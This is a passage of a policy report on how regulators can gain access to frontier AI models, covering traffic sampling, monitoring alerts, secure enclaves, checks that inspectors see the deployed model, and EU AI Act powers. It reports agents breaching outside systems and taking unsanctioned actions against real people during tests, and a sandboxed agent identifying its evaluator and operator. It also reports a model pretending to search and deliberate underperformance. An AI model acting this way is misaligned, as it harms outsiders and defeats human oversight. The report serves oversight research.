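| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

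The paper calls AL1 black-box access, but AL1 includes reasoning text and model versions without safeguards, which count as grey-box access in this report. A developer that says it has given evaluators "black-box access" could mean either, and the difference is large. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sensibly recommends that auditors publish what access they had and what methods they used, so that readers can judge the result.

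The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got only about a week. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents don't help much if nobody has time to read them. However, a developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so that the tested version differs from the one it releases.

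The paper judges that developers could provide AL2 today with existing security measures. That seems right for the model access, since developers have provided most of these features at one time or another. The levels rest on public information, though, and the paper invites companies and regulators to pick and choose among their contents, which regulators should do. Someone checking whether a filter works has no use for most of AL3, and someone investigating an incident may need its full transcripts but no gradients. Permanent supervisors would also be less constrained by the 20 days, because they could prepare their tests before a new model arrived.

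### What only a live system can provide

All three levels mostly concern tests that somebody designs. A running system also produces evidence about what people and agents do with it.

Samples of real traffic are the most direct evidence of how often a problem occurs. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, after software had removed account details and identifying information. To predict how a new model would behave, they cut old conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. When the true rate of a type of prohibited content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

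In one very large error, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. A regulator could ask developers to file such predictions before a release and then compare them with the observed rates. A large error would show that the company understood its system less well than it thought.

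The sample left out business customers, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and software built on OpenAI's models. These exclusions protect privacy, but they remove most of the agents that a regulator would worry about. OpenAI has records of its internal agents, and in a separate experiment the same researchers replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. A regulator should ask for both user and internal traffic, and for a list of what each sample excludes.

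It also matters who selects the conversations. In a copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI then offered to hand over only the conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order to produce all 20 million. The judge was applying the rules of evidence in lawsuits, but a regulator has a similar reason to want the whole sample, because it can't work out how common a problem is by looking only at conversations in which the problem appeared.

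The judge considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material adequate protection for users' privacy. OpenAI (2025) had argued in a court filing that removing names, contact details and account numbers still leaves people's finances, immigration problems and trading strategies in the text. OpenAI was right about this, though it had an interest in resisting the order. Software can search the sample on the developer's servers, so that inspectors read only the conversations it flags and a small random selection.

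Retrieving old conversations is also slow. OpenAI compresses them for storage and can then search them only by a few details, such as the date. It has to decompress the text before anyone can search for a phrase. A developer that knows in advance what its regulator will want can set aside a random sample each day, which should take much less work.

A regulator can answer some questions without using private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large problem in a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

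Alerts from the developer's own monitoring are usually easier to share than traffic because the developer has already collected them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor examines its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion and rates the severity of problems. It had flagged every problem that employees reported, and others that they hadn't. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't include problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

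Alerts are good evidence of what the company knew and when, but a less reliable measure of safety. The number of alerts can fall because the system has improved or because someone has made the monitor less sensitive. Inspectors therefore need to know how the monitor works and when its settings changed. They should also see a sample of sessions it did not flag. Alerts can expose confidential code and unfixed security weaknesses, so a leak could be damaging even though the files are small.

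A change log records when the developer altered the model, its system instructions, its safeguards or its tools. Without one, an inspector may attribute an improvement to a new model when it came from a new filter. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. They could not fully separate the causes, partly because OpenAI had updated the system instructions during that time.

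An inspector can partly check a change log from outside. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the spread of a system's answers under fixed conditions, and later measuring how far new answers differ from it. Suppose an inspector sends the same 500 questions every week, many times each. If the answers suddenly shift by much more than their normal random variation and the log has no entry for that week, the inspector can ask what caused the shift. Some of the questions should stay secret and change over time. This method needs only black-box access, but it can't identify which component changed.

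A real-time feed would send some of these records to the regulator as the system produces them. The Hugging Face breach shows why that speed matters and why it might not be enough. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. During that week, a feed of confirmed incidents would have contained nothing about the breach. If the feed had instead covered everything the agents did, it would have included the attack, but the regulator would have had to recognise it before OpenAI did.

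A narrow feed is more realistic. It could include the number of severe alerts, the number of agents able to reach outside networks, and a warning whenever logging stops. The connection would take engineering work to build and would be a target for hackers, which are good reasons to leave out conversations and code. Inspectors who see something worrying can ask for the underlying logs.

### How many conversations an inspector needs

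Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of conversations. If an inspector reads *n* conversations chosen independently at random, the probability that none contains it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the inspector needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *f* is small, this gives *n* ≈ 3/*f*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

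| How often the behaviour occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.01% |

An inspector who finds no examples of a behaviour in 30,000 random conversations can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 10,000. With only 1,000 clean conversations, that limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at hundreds of millions of conversations a month, so even a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen dozens of times a month.

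If reviewers miss half of the examples, the required sample doubles. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their software would detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could detect behaviours that occurred in at least 0.003% of them, or 1 in 35,000, which means a required sample of roughly 20/*f* instead of 3/*f*.

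Targeted search reduces the number of conversations an inspector must read compared with random sampling. If a filter flags a share *q* of all conversations and catches a share *s* of the bad ones, the behaviour's frequency rises from *f* overall to *fs*/*q* among flagged conversations. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a filter that flags 1% of traffic and catches 80% of the bad cases raises the frequency to 0.8%, so an inspector needs to read about 375 flagged conversations instead of 30,000 random ones. Software still has to scan about 37,500 conversations to produce those 375, but people read far fewer private messages.

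Real filters can be much weaker than this. OpenAI searched for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and found problems about twice as often there, which would only halve the reading an inspector must do to find the same number of problems. If a filter flags nothing, the inspector has also learned little about kinds of misbehaviour its designers didn't think of, so a random sample is still necessary.

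White-box access allows a different kind of targeted search. Angell and colleagues altered their models' activations to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

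Unlike a filter, this method recovers the true rate. But the rate applies to one particular request, and rewording the request can change it by several orders of magnitude. An inspector also needs traffic to learn how often real users make that request.

### Matching access to the question

Regulators can keep access proportionate by first deciding what they need to find out, then requesting more access only if the first answer doesn't settle the question. They can answer several important questions, including whether a company has hidden an incident, without access to the model.

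| Regulatory question | Least intrusive access likely to answer it | When to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public system produce a particular harmful output? | Black-box access | The system refuses, and the inspector needs to know why |
| Has the system changed since the last inspection? | Repeated black-box tests, compared with the change log | The answers shift and the log has no explanation |
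| Is the model unable to do something dangerous, or only unwilling? | Grey-box access to a version without safeguards | The model appears to do badly on purpose |
| How often does a known problem occur in a public product? | The developer's counts from a random sample, with inspectors checking some of the conversations | The counts differ from the inspectors' own |
| Are a developer's published test results accurate? | Full internal test reports, and a rerun of a few tests | The rerun gives different results |
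| Did the developer report every serious incident it knew about? | Alert logs compared with incident reports | Alerts are missing, or staff accounts contradict them |
| Is an internal agent causing harm now? | A narrow real-time feed of alerts | A severe alert appears or logging stops |
| What did the agents do during an incident? | Complete transcripts and staff interviews | The transcripts have gaps or faked records |
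| Why did the agents do it? | The ability to run the models involved, and searches of training records | Those searches point to a cause that only new training experiments can test |
| Does the model have a hidden trigger? | White-box access on the developer's servers | The tests suggest a trigger, and training records could show where it came from |

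## Running access securely and confirming the right model is shown

Regulators have to gather evidence without exposing the model to theft or revealing their tests to the company. They also have to confirm that the model they examine is the one people use. Neither task has a standard procedure, but evaluators and researchers have tried several methods since 2024.

### From request to deletion

If a regulator wants to know whether a developer's newest model could help someone write malware if its safeguards failed, its written request should state that question, the exact system and version, the kind of access and the dates. The regulator may need to insist on enough time, since Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The request should also name the staff who will take part. The company can then give each of them a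 personal login that expires, rather than a shared one, so that it is possible to tell later who did what.

Inspectors usually bring their own test software, and the company will want to know that it doesn't copy the model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dealt with this in a 2024 pilot. Each organisation supplied invented data in the same format as its real files, so a researcher could write the test without seeing anything confidential. Both organisations approved the code before it ran.

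During the session, inspectors run the agreed tests and record the results, with a company engineer available to fix faults. If they find something unexpected, they also need a quick way to widen the scope, such as same-day written approval from a senior official.

After the inspection, the company should be able to correct factual errors and mark trade secrets, but not rewrite the conclusions. If inspectors have found a working way around a safeguard, they should tell the company immediately and keep the details out of any public report. The company then cancels the inspectors' logins, and both sides delete their temporary copies. But if the inspectors suspect a violation, the regulator should keep an encrypted copy of the relevant transcripts until any appeals end, because it may have to prove the violation in court a year later.

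### Four ways to run the tests

The simplest option is the company's ordinary API, the paid connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model. It is cheap and available immediately, and if the regulator uses an unremarkable customer account, the company can't easily give it special treatment. But the company's servers receive every question in readable form. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may do well only because it was trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) acknowledges that evaluators have long relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. Evaluators have little means of checking that companies keep those promises.

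A dedicated API can remove the rate limits and refusals, which the malware question requires. The company still sees the questions, and now also knows they come from the regulator. Removing safeguards also makes the tests more dangerous. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. In one such test in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

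The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers. A regulator should give agents internet access only when the test needs it, and should monitor outgoing traffic.

Inspectors can work with the weights, read internal records and question engineers in a secure room at the company, without any copy of the model leaving the building. This takes more of everyone's time, so it suits an investigation better than a routine test. The inspectors depend on the company's equipment, which may let the company see what they are doing.

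A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model into the enclave and the regulator loads the tests, and neither sees the other's files.

| Method | Access it can support | Can the developer see the tests? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Black-box | Yes | Refusals and rate limits hide what the model can do |
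| Dedicated API | Black-box and most grey-box | Yes | A stolen login opens a model without safeguards |
| Secure room | All levels, plus records and interviews | Probably, if it owns the equipment | Slow, and the company controls what is on the machines |
| Secure enclave | Tests prepared in advance | No, if the enclave works as intended | Hard to use with the largest models |

### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

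The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

Encryption alone wouldn't keep the regulator's questions private if software inside the enclave sent them to the developer, so both sides need to know exactly what software is running. They can identify it by its hash, a short code that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hashes of the software it has loaded. If the software is public and always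 compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and compare the hashes. Each side also includes a new random number in its request, so an old attestation won't pass the check.

*Double Blind Evals* describes a test in seven steps, using free software called PySyft from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the scoring code.
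2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions first.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret passages blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
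7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

The 2024 pilot tested an early version of this with one five-row biology dataset and GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own. It took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

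The pilots that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real confidential data. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

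Those guarantees had gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its proprietary code in time, so AVERI went ahead without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. The larger problem is that enclaves protect users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company it was testing, though less than it would have with an ordinary API. A regulator should ask for a different cloud provider, or at least verify the attestation independently.

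In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave also publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the final score. Anyone can later confirm that a particular model received that score without seeing the model or the questions.

Their prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The enclave caused little of the delay. The prototype ran on ordinary processors, which produced only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured enclaves on an H100, the type of graphics chip that Google's pilot used. The enclave reduced total output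 by about 3% when the chip served 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it served one.

Model size is the more serious limit. The H100 in Google's pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, and every connection between them would need protection too. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that even the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Google's pilot tested one of its smaller models, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for the largest ones. An enclave that blocks outgoing traffic is also poorly suited to testing an agent that needs the internet.

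### Checking that inspectors see the model users get

A company could show inspectors a safer model than the one it sells. It could also show them the wrong one by accident, because providers don't always know how their own systems are running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the company's models from choosing the most likely next word, so they sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters.

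Comparing hashes is the easiest check. The developer registers the hash of each model it releases, and the inspectors confirm that the model in their session has the same hash. The register should also cover the system instructions, filters and settings. A matching hash proves that the inspectors have the registered file, but not that the company's public servers run it.

Attestation can close that gap if the developer runs its product in enclaves. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave checks the model's hash against the public audit record and does not start if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. This requires developers to rebuild their serving systems, and Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle. Mathematical proofs that need no special hardware are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that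 takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

Until developers adopt attestation, regulators will mostly have to compare outputs. But two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order changes with how busy the server is. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even though it always chose the word it rated most likely.

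*Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead compares two collections of answers, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. If answers differ much more between the collections than within them, the service is probably running something else. Another method, LLMmap, sends carefully chosen questions and matches the replies to a library of known models.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model connections examined at three services, 11 failed the LLMmap check. Connections sold as GPT-5, for example, looked more like a small open model. To measure the error rates, the researchers also set up six connections of their own and secretly substituted the model in three of them. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of checks on honest connections, so error would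 explain only about one of the 11 failures. The result shows that customers have difficulty noticing substitution, but it isn't evidence that frontier developers substitute models, because the services tested were resellers.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as it does through the developer's own API. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through those services and 84% through Google's API.

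Small changes are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish several models from compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely to save money, but it did no better than guessing. When only a fifth of a service's answers came from a compressed version, the equality test flagged the service about as rarely as it would flag one that used only the original model.

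*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this kind of partial substitution. The tester feeds each answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates how surprising it is:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is the surprise at token *t* (the negative logarithm of the trusted copy's probability for it), and *Hₜ* and *σₜ*² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the copy's probabilities. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers slightly more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for any batch-wide shift. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The service fails if its count is higher than that of 95% of honest batches run under whichever of 16 to 19 ordinary settings produces the most such answers.

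| Test | Sample | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, all answers substituted | 100 queries per connection | 3% | 5% |
| Equality test, all answers substituted | 600 requests per connection | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| API-TAIL, one answer in ten substituted | 200 requests per check | At most 6.9%, across 26 services | 1% in the median case, 100% in the worst |

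An API-TAIL check cost less than $0.16 in API charges. It completely missed one case, the previous release of the same model running on the original developer's own platform with default settings. Doubling the sample to 400 requests made no difference. This failure matters to regulators because a developer that showed inspectors one version and sold another would probably use two closely related models.

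API-TAIL needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) raises this as a problem with many identity tests. A regulator is better placed because it can collect answers through an ordinary customer account and then score them against the registered model during a supervised session.

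A regulator could get a much more sensitive test by requiring developers to record each answer's random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices a model makes. Karvonen and colleagues' method gives each possible next token *i* a score of *ℓᵢ* + *T*·*gᵢ*, where *ℓᵢ* is the model's own rating, *T* is a setting for how much its answers vary, and *gᵢ* is noise generated from the seed. The model picks the token with the highest score. A tester with the same model and seed can recalculate every choice, and more than 98% of tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, the gap between the two tokens' scores shows whether rounding could explain the difference. The method distinguished compressed models from originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less reliable for very small changes when the tester used a different type of chip, so regulators should ask for the same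 hardware the developer uses.

Recorded seeds would also help with internal systems, where the regulator can't pose as a customer. Inspectors could replay a random sample of logged agent sessions through the registered model, although this can't reveal sessions the company never logged.

Regulators should investigate a failed test before imposing a penalty. If a regulator tested each of five developers weekly with a 3% false alarm rate, it would get about eight false alarms a year. Repeating the failed tests would remove most of them, unless the same harmless cause produced both failures. Zhang and colleagues caution that a pass applies only to the period of the test. Regulators should therefore repeat the checks at unannounced times, with questions that resemble ordinary use.

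### Who keeps the record

A complete log of an inspection helps the company notice a stolen login and check whether the inspectors stayed within the agreed scope. But the logged questions also reveal what the regulator suspects, and the company could train its next model to pass the same tests. EU rules let the Commission have logging switched off for this reason, but without a log, nobody can investigate misuse.

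The company can log who connected, when, for how long and how much computing they used, while the regulator keeps the record of questions and answers. The regulator can give the company a hash of the test files at the start, so that any later change to them would be detectable. If the company disputes a finding, a judge or an agreed expert can check the files against that hash without showing them to the company.

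A regulator can best keep its test questions private by running them in an enclave. With an ordinary or dedicated API, the questions pass through the company's servers, and the regulator has to trust that nobody keeps them. It should assume that the company has seen any question it sends this way, and save its most valuable tests for an enclave.

### The regulator as a target

A regulator that inspects several developers will hold logins to unreleased models, unpublished tests and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, so a thief could learn more from the regulator than from any one developer. AISI is already an obvious target. According to the think tank CEPA, it was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos before release.

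The models under test can also be a security threat. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's precautions. In July, AISI used frontier models to search its platform for security mistakes, and in October it described further changes to its testing environment and the work that remained.

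A regulator can best protect companies' material by holding less of it. It can often leave raw transcripts on the developer's servers and take only the results and the evidence for them. It should store each company's material separately, so that one break-in doesn't expose them all, and hire outsiders to test its security by attacking its systems. It should also have to tell developers promptly about a breach, just as developers have to report their own incidents.

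Users' conversations need stricter limits because users have no part in the negotiations. Enclaves can also help here. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on patient data without moving the data out of the hospital. A regulator could similarly run its analysis software on logs kept by the developer and receive only totals. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data.

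Even a total can identify someone if the group is small, and inspectors will still have to read some conversations. The law should therefore forbid the regulator from passing conversations to the police, tax or immigration authorities. Otherwise, these agencies could use a chatbot inspection to search users' private messages without a warrant.

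## Writing the legal power to demand access

In May 2026 the European Commission wanted access to advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic but had no power to demand it. According to the American radio station KFGO, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had volunteered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. No other government has set out such a power in as much detail.

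### Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, describe the information and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider is still responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

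Article 92, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases the AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The risk ground doesn't require it to ask for documents first, so it is probably the better route in an emergency.

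Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it learns by telling a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall in "extreme cases" when asked about OpenAI's agents.

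In answers published before its formal powers took effect, the European Commission said that informal "technical compliance dialogues" were its first tool of choice and that it might use the formal powers where these dialogues were not enough.

None of the three articles lets officials enter a company's premises unannounced. The Commission has that power under some other laws. Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a surprise inspection of the online shop Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under EU rules on foreign subsidies. Surprise visits are less useful when the evidence is on servers in another country, but without them an AI developer always has some time to prepare.

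### What an access decision can require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Each access decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and a deadline. The decision may also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider can't formally comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

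The Commission can ask for API or internal access to a model, and for access to its source code, weights or hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Access may include everything the provider gives its own employees. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's evaluator similar access to its monitoring in March.

Tying inspectors' access to what employees have is clever drafting, because the rule stays current as the technology changes. If engineers get a better tool for searching agent logs next year, inspectors can ask for it too. A company will also find it hard to argue that a form of access is technically impossible when its own employees have it. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so inspectors need a reason to request model weights.

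The Commission may also make a provider turn off logging of its visit, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential.

The rules on live data do not clearly require a provider to supply a feed. The Commission decides how, and for how long, a provider shares real-time or near-real-time information, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method, but this provision is in an article about sending documents. The Commission would have to base a demand for continuous monitoring alerts on Article 91 or 92, and a provider could reply that Article 91 covers specific information, not an open-ended stream. A new law should explicitly state the duty to supply live data.

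The word "model" creates a similar problem. Article 92 gives access to a general-purpose AI model, but the cause of an incident may be a filter, a permission or a monitor whose output nobody was reading. The references to infrastructure and system state cover some of this. Article 91 is probably the safer basis for obtaining old logs and alerts.

### Urgency, defence and time limits

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It needs both an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Keeping a model off the market wouldn't stop an agent that is attacking outsiders from inside the company. The Commission could try to order something else, since a market ban is only one example in the text, but the power would be clearer if the text mentioned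 internal use.

A provider accused of a violation gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file under a confidentiality agreement.

The Commission can require companies to justify secrecy claims document by document and to provide versions it can share. If they don't, it may treat the material as not confidential. This discourages companies from labeling everything a trade secret. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before the material is shared further.

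The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the day it stops if the conduct continues. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court. These limits suit ordinary violations better than concealment. A false answer to a regulator is arguably a single act, so a company whose lie stays hidden for five years may escape a fine if the Commission has taken no formal steps in the case. Failing to report an incident might count as continuing conduct, but the regulation doesn't settle this. A drafter can avoid the problem by starting the period when the regulator discovers the hidden fact and setting a longer final limit.

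The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A misleading answer is therefore riskier, because the case may not stay closed.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, across the US, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions seem to have been about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission asked them what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after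 release.

According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, the letters were titled "Simple request for information" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In EU competition law, a company has to answer only if the Commission issues a formal decision, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer to a simple request. Articles 91 and 101 of the AI Act don't make this distinction, and Stan reported that refusing a request is punishable on its own. But according to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. A law should state whether the first letter is binding, because a company that thinks it can ignore the letter gains several weeks.

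The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. According to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public and had voluntarily handed over documents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

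*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The European Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their answers. So as of 6 December it had not demanded access to either company's models, and there is no public sign that it has done so with any other developer. It may be preparing to, since its *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations.

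Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* asked whether the AI Office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. They have quickly become routine, but the Office has not yet used its power to demand model access. Lawfare notes that early investigations under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, changed how platforms behaved even though none led to a fine in the first year. AI developers may react the same way. But the Commission has asked how many incidents occurred, and it can't tell from a written reply whether the company has left any out. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers urge the EU to move on to evaluations and build the capacity to check such claims.

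### Access without a clear duty

American policy has alternated between voluntary arrangements and coercion. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

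Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and Congress did not design them for testing AI models. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company threatened with export controls may well cooperate, probably faster than one threatened with a fine. But it can't know what access would satisfy the government, and officials don't gain a lasting right to see logs or retest a model.

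Voluntary testing agreements are a friendlier way to get access than legal demands. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AISI also relies on companies' consent. Its work on Claude Mythos shows that voluntary access can produce serious testing, and engineers who have chosen to cooperate are likely to be more helpful than those ordered to. But a developer with something to hide can refuse, or offer only the model it is comfortable showing.

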